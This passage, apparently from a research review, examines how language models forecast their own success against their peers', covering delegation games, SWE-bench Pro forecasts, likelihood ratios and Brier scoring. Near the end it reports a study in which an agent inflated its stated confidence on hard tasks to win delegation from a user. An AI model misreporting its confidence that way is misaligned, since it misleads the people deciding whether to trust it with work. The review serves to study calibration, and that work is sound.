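*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the view that models have knowledge specific to themselves. A model's explanations of its own answers helped outside predictors anticipate its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. Reasoning models might have this advantage because they have seen their own working, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning first, also had it.

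These findings conflict, because they all concern whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. But the experiments differed in several ways. The clearest positive result came from large models predicting simple features of short answers, while the negative results came mostly from small models predicting the effects of changes to a prompt.

### Choosing when to pass a question to a teammate

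Another way to test whether a model knows its own chances is to give it a reason to use that knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes the Delegate Game, in which a model first sees how a simulated teammate did on earlier questions. The model then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, and tries to maximise the number the team gets right. A model that knows its own limits should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

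Ackerman compared these choices with the models' results when they had to answer every question themselves. He adjusted for clues to difficulty such as a question's subject and length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the correlation was never above about 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when he compared the choices with the models' uncertainty instead of their correctness. Newer models generally did better, though few succeeded on all four sets of questions.

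This is evidence that models can act on information about their chances of success, but it does not show that the information is specific to them. The adjustments did not account for how other AI models did on the same questions, so a model could do well by passing on questions that are hard for AI models in general. Checking whether one model's choices also predict other models' mistakes would settle this, possibly without a new experiment, since all the models faced the same sets of questions.

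In the game, nearly all the models passed more questions to the teammate when the teammate was better, but some rarely passed even when the teammate had a perfect record. OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering, GPT-5 most of all. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever made the team more accurate than its better member would have been alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

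The models' refusal to hand questions to a better teammate looks like overplacement, but it mostly reflected a general habit of answering and not a low opinion of the teammate. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the game, describes a version without a teammate, in which models could only answer or pass. The general pattern was the same, with Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passing on too many questions and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passing on too few.

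In a second game, Ackerman told models that their previous answer to a question had been wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different answer. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said. Several models did this to some extent without special training, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. The models that did well were not the same as in the Delegate Game, which suggests that knowing what one will say and knowing whether it will be right are separate abilities.

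### When unequal information can explain a gap

Moore and Healy's account of overplacement depends on people's evidence being partly about themselves. Suppose a model initially forecasts that every model will solve 50% of a set of questions, then gets evidence that the questions are easy. If it can estimate only their difficulty for AI models in general, it should raise its forecasts for itself and its peers equally, perhaps to 70%. If it forecasts 75% for itself and 70% for its peers, unequal information cannot explain the 5-point gap.

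In the exam forecasts collected by Blandfort and Pawar, models forecast better results for themselves than for other models. Knowing which subjects they were good at could hardly have produced this gap, because it was largest when the models had only a description of the test and no questions to try, and forecasts made under those conditions barely tracked their results.

A model may know roughly how capable it is without knowing which questions it will get right. It might have learned in training that it belongs to a new and powerful generation of models, and reasonably give itself better odds on every question. Neither pairwise calibration nor ordinary correlations would detect this general self-knowledge.

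Moran and Whiting found that how often a model said it could answer was a poor guide to how often it was right. Models that said yes unusually often on one benchmark also tended to do so on others, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. This looks more like a habit of answering yes than knowledge of overall ability. But the researchers asked models only about themselves, so a model with this habit might have said yes just as often about other models.

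A model that works through a task before giving its forecast, as the reasoning models did with the competition problems, has evidence about its own success that it lacks about its peers'. This may still explain a gap between its forecasts for itself and for its peers. If it does, the gap should shrink when researchers prevent the model from trying the task first, or show it the peer's attempt as well as its own.

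## Deciding whether an above-average rating shows miscalibration

When a model forecasts a higher success rate for itself than for its peers, it may be wrong about itself, wrong about its peers, wrong about both, or right. Whether it overplaces itself depends on the difference between the two errors described earlier:

overplacement = overestimation of itself − overestimation of peers

### Four models that do equally well

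Suppose four models and their peers all solve 60% of a set of tasks. Since none is better than the others, a model shows overplacement if it forecasts a higher success rate for itself than for its peers.

| Model | Own forecast | Peer forecast | Gap | Overestimation of itself | Overestimation of peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| B | 60 | 45 | +15 | 0 | −15 |
| C | 80 | 60 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
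| D | 50 | 40 | +10 | −10 | −20 |

Model A overestimates its own success rate by 20 points but rates itself the same as other models, while Model B forecasts its own success rate exactly but rates itself 15 points above other models. Rating itself above others is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be miscalibrated about itself.

Model C's gap comes entirely from overestimating itself, which is what people usually mean when they call someone overconfident for claiming to be above average. Model D underestimates itself but still rates itself above its peers, as models did on average in Blandfort and Pawar's exam test when they saw only a description. Training Model D to be humbler could close its gap by lowering its forecast for itself to 40%, but this would double that forecast's error.

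If a model is better or worse than its peers, the gap also includes the real difference:

gap = true advantage + overestimation of itself − overestimation of peers

A model that solves 75% of the tasks when its peers solve 60% should show a gap of 15 points.

People who wrongly rate themselves above average tend to resemble Model C. Before a mountain race, Engeler and Häubl asked runners to predict their own finishing time and the average time. According to IESE Insight's *Overconfident?*, those who wrongly expected to beat the average had mostly misjudged their own times. Those who wrongly expected to be slower than average predicted their own times fairly accurately but overestimated the other runners.

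Research2Reality, a science news site, reports that 48% of the 966 runners predicted a better-than-average time and that 81% of these were right. *Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error* calls a correct claim to be above average a hit and a false one a false alarm. By these definitions, about 39% of all the runners made hits and 9% made false alarms. But a hit can still involve a large error, since a runner could beat the average, as she predicted, but finish an hour later than she expected.

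### What the SWE-bench Pro figures can show

Kaddour and colleagues published forecasts and success rates for three agents on the same 100 software problems, but no peer forecasts for new attempts. We can still compare each agent's forecast after the attempt with the other two agents' average success rate. The difference, called the excess here, has two parts:

excess = true advantage + overestimation of itself

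| Agent | Forecast after the attempt | Others' average success rate | Excess | True advantage | Overestimation of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73 | 24.5 | 48.5 | +10.5 | +38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 31 | 46 | −9 | +55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 | 28.5 | 32.5 | −1.5 | +34 |

GPT has the largest excess, but 10.5 points of that reflect its real lead over the other agents. Gemini overestimated itself by 17 points more than GPT did, and has a slightly smaller excess only because it was the weakest of the three. The forecasts made before the attempt give excesses of 45.5 points for GPT, 68 for Gemini and 35.5 for Claude.

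Each excess of 30 to 50 points compares an agent's forecast of its own success with the other agents' measured success. It equals how much better the agent thinks it is than its rivals only if the agent would have forecast their success exactly, which is unlikely for agents that were so wrong about themselves.

The agents were not asked to forecast each other's success rates, so we can't tell whether they overplaced themselves. GPT forecast a 73% success rate for itself. If it had also forecast 73% for the other agents, it would have placed itself 10.5 points too low relative to them, because its actual success rate was 10.5 points higher than theirs. If it had correctly forecast 24.5% for them, it would have placed itself 38 points too high. An agent overplaces itself if its forecast for the others is lower than their actual success rate plus its overestimation of itself. That threshold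 is 62.5% for GPT and Claude and 86% for Gemini.

The agents' reviews of each other's fixes give a rough estimate of overplacement. GPT rated its own model's fixes 23 percentage points more likely to be correct than Gemini's, but its success rate on the full 100 tasks was only 13 points higher, which leaves about 10 points of overplacement. Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points above its own, 6 points more than the real difference, so it placed itself slightly too low. These reviews judged finished work on only 25 tasks, where the success rates may have been different. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that favouring one's own work cannot explain the overconfidence, because both models were also too optimistic about each other's fixes.

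### How informative a gap is

A gap could still be a useful warning sign of miscalibration, even though it proves nothing by itself. Doctors judge a medical test by comparing how often it is positive in people with and without the disease. Researchers can judge a gap in the same way, with a *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = share of miscalibrated cases with a gap / share of other cases with a gap

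If the ratio is 1, a gap is no evidence either way. The further the ratio is above 1, the more a gap should raise our estimate of the chance that the model is miscalibrated. If the ratio is below 1, a gap should lower that estimate.

Measuring the ratio takes many models and many sets of tasks, with each combination counting as one case. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as a gap and as miscalibration. They might require a gap of at least 5 points, and count a model as miscalibrated if it overestimates its own success rate by at least 10. Here are invented results for 100 cases with easy tasks:

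| | Overestimates itself | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 18 | 48 |
| No gap | 2 | 32 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

In this example, 20 of every 100 cases involve overestimation. A gap appears in 18 of those 20 cases (90%) and in 48 of the other 80 (60%), so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Finding a gap raises the chance of overestimation from 20% to 27% (18 in 66), while finding none lowers it to 6% (2 in 34). Finding no gap is therefore more informative than finding one.

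The ratio can mislead if researchers mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose they add 100 cases with hard tasks, on which overestimation is common and gaps are rare:

| Tasks | Gap when the model overestimates itself | Gap when it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 1.5 |
| Hard | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1.5 |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 52 of 100 (52%) | 0.8 |

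At each level of difficulty, a gap makes overestimation more likely. When the levels are combined, a gap seems to make it less likely, because most gaps come from easy tasks and most overestimation comes from hard ones.

People's ratings show a similar reversal. Burson, Larrick and Soll (2005), in *Social Comparison and Confidence*, had 75 students make estimates on ten topics, such as the years in which writers won the Nobel Prize. They made the same questions easy or hard by changing how close an answer had to be, for example within 30 years or within 5. The students gave their confidence in each answer and then estimated how they ranked against the others. They were more overconfident on topics where they ranked themselves higher, and the average rankings accounted for 71% of the differences in overconfidence between topics. But within every topic, students ranked themselves lower and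 were more overconfident on the hard version than on the easy one.

Krueger and Heck (2021), in *The End of Overconfidence*, reproduced this pattern with 5,000 simulated people, each with a true score, an estimate of that score and an estimate of the average person's score. Across all 5,000, overestimation and the gap between the two estimates had a correlation of +0.25. When they averaged the estimates at each level of true score, the correlation was −0.98. Each extra point of true score raised people's estimates of their own score by 0.55 points on average and their estimates of the average person's score by 0.20. The gap therefore grew by 0.35 points while overestimation shrank by 0.45.

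Researchers should also avoid using the same measurement on both sides of the comparison. If they use overplacement instead of the gap as the warning sign, a model that happens to do badly on the test will seem both to overestimate and to overplace itself more. Burson and colleagues avoided this by measuring overplacement on one set of questions and overconfidence on another, and still found a correlation of about 0.35. If researchers use the gap, the shared measurement is the model's own forecast, so they could ask for the forecast twice and use one answer on each side.

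The studies of coding forecasts cannot supply a likelihood ratio, even if someone adds the missing peer forecasts. All the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested overestimated themselves, as did all those in Barkan and colleagues' test on Python problems. The ratio also requires knowing how often models that judge themselves accurately give above-average ratings, and these tests included no such models. Researchers would need to include tasks that models find easier than they expect.

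### How sure the numbers are

With 100 tasks, a success rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 9 points. GPT's measured advantage of 10.5 points has a margin of about 11 points if the three agents' results are independent, so its lead is uncertain. But GPT overestimated itself by 38 points, which is far too large an error to be chance.

A common way to find the margin for overplacement is the bootstrap. Researchers draw tasks at random from the test, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the test contains, then recalculate overplacement from this sample. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. Whenever they draw a task, they should include every model's forecast and result for it, because several models tend to fail the same hard tasks, and much of that shared difficulty cancels out when the models are compared.

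An evaluation needs many different tasks, even if it runs each one many times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied independently around their average, so averaging removed that variation. But different models' average errors on the same questions were correlated at 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 with measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Some of this correlation may come from faults in the questions or the answer key, which only a wider range of questions would reveal.

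Models from different developers also make similar errors. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or base architecture made more similar errors, but the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between families.

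Ten models that overestimate themselves are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence. If *n* models' results have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they give about as much information about the average model as this many unrelated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten versions of one model with a correlation of 0.8, this is 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. To generalise to new models, researchers can resample whole model families as well as tasks. Blandfort and Pawar resampled combinations of model and evaluation, and three of their models appeared twice, with and without reasoning. Their intervals may therefore be too narrow for conclusions about untested models.

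Agreement between models can be misleading for the same reason. For 87% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the agent would succeed. Only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

### Scoring each forecast

Suppose three models each solve six of ten tasks and forecast an average success rate of 60%:

| Forecast for the six solved tasks | Forecast for the four failed tasks | Overestimation | Brier score |
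|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 90 | 0 | 0.54 |

None of these models overestimates itself on average, but the last one's forecasts are worse than useless for choosing tasks. The Brier score, where lower is better, exposes this. It also rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of success is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

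The second term does not depend on the forecast, so the score is lowest when *f* equals *p*. Moore and Healy paid their students using a version of this rule that covered all eleven possible quiz scores. If there were only two possible outcomes, the payment would be two dollars minus twice the squared error.

On SWE-bench Pro, the agents' Brier scores were poor even when the reviewer was looking for bugs:

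| Model | Before the attempt | After | After, looking for bugs | Always forecasting the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than all nine of the agents' scores.

### From a gap to a verdict

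A researcher who finds that a model rates itself above its peers can work through these checks in order.

1. Repeat the questions in separate sessions, with several wordings, and with any direct comparison reversed. If the gap disappears or changes sign, it came from the wording. If it remains, the model does forecast more success for itself than for its peers, which may or may not be an error.

2. Measure both success rates under the conditions stated in the questions, and subtract the real difference from the gap. If the 95% interval for the result is entirely above zero, the model places itself too high on these tasks. If it is entirely below zero, the model places itself too low in spite of the gap. If it includes zero, the test has not shown an error in either direction. This check is impossible if the peers were "AI models in general", which have no definite success rate, but the next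 two still apply.

3. Compare the model's own forecast with its own success rate. If they match, any overplacement comes from underestimating its peers, as with Model B. If the forecast is too high, the model overestimates itself, and this is true whether or not there is a gap. If the forecast is too low, the model underestimates itself, and calling it overconfident without saying "relative to its peers" would be misleading.

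4. Check the single forecasts for calibration, and use the Brier score to compare them with a constant forecast. If the average is right but the stated probabilities do not match how often the model succeeds, the model is still miscalibrated. Only if both are accurate can the researcher call it well calibrated on these tasks.

5. If the model overplaces itself, show it its own and its peers' results on similar tasks, then ask again about new ones. If the overplacement disappears, missing information is a sufficient explanation. If it remains, see whether the model makes equally large errors when it compares two other models. A bias towards itself is a reasonable conclusion only if it does not.

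6. Change what the model gains from a high forecast. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told an AI agent its true chance of being right and let it choose what confidence to report to a user deciding whether to delegate a task. The agent reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was low. If forecasts rise when a high one wins work, they are at least partly a sales pitch and may not reflect a mistaken estimate.

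7. Repeat the test with other kinds of task. In a study of people, Li (2024) found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks such as forecasting baseball and guessing weights. Until someone has done this for the model, the verdict applies only to the kind of task in the test.

### Which decisions depend on which error

The choice between a model and a peer depends on placement. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, analysed systems in which one model handles a question first and can pass it to a second, more expensive one. The best rule is to pass the question on when:

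second model's chance of being right − first model's chance of being right > cost of passing

When a model decides whether to keep a task or pass it to a peer, equal errors in its forecasts for the two models cancel out. Suppose the overhead of passing on a task is equivalent to a 5-point drop in the success rate. Model A, which forecasts 80% for itself and its peer when both succeed 60% of the time, correctly keeps the work. Model B, which forecasts 60% for itself and 45% for the peer, would also be right to keep it. But if the peer solved 75% of the tasks and Model B's forecasts stayed the same, Model B would still keep the work and lose 75 − 60 − 5 = 10 percentage points per task, even though its forecast for itself is exactly right.

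A model's confidence in itself can be enough to decide which tasks to hand to a second model, if the second model is about equally good at every task. Handing over a task then helps most where the first model is least likely to succeed. This fails when the second model is a specialist. A general model that is unsure about a legal question gains nothing by handing it to a model that is good only at chemistry.

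*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) therefore estimates the chance that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. This estimate counts the gains from passing a question to the large model but not the losses, which occur when the small model is right and the large one is wrong. The difference in the rule above is the gains minus the losses.

A model needs calibrated forecasts to decide whether to attempt a task. Suppose a success earns one dollar and a failure costs two, so the task is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 67%. Model A would accept because it forecasts 80%, but with a true success rate of 60% it would lose an average of 20 cents per task, even though its placement relative to other models is accurate. Suvarna and colleagues say that choosing how many turns to use and how much to think also requires an accurate forecast.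 They include escalating to a stronger model, but that generally requires a forecast for the stronger model as well.

Models can make such choices well when they have the relevant probabilities. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested whether models delegate work to a partner when doing so has the lowest expected cost. In one example, delegating a job has an expected cost of 3.18 and using a backup costs 3.5, so delegating is right even if the partner has just failed at an unrelated job. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in 962 of 972 decisions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 787.

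But a model's choice to keep a task is weak evidence of how it rates itself. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence expressing either confidence or doubt into models' reasoning before they decided whether to answer a problem themselves or delegate it to a tool. Across 18 experiments with open models, models delegated more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its decision on a problem was only weakly related to whether it could have solved that problem alone.
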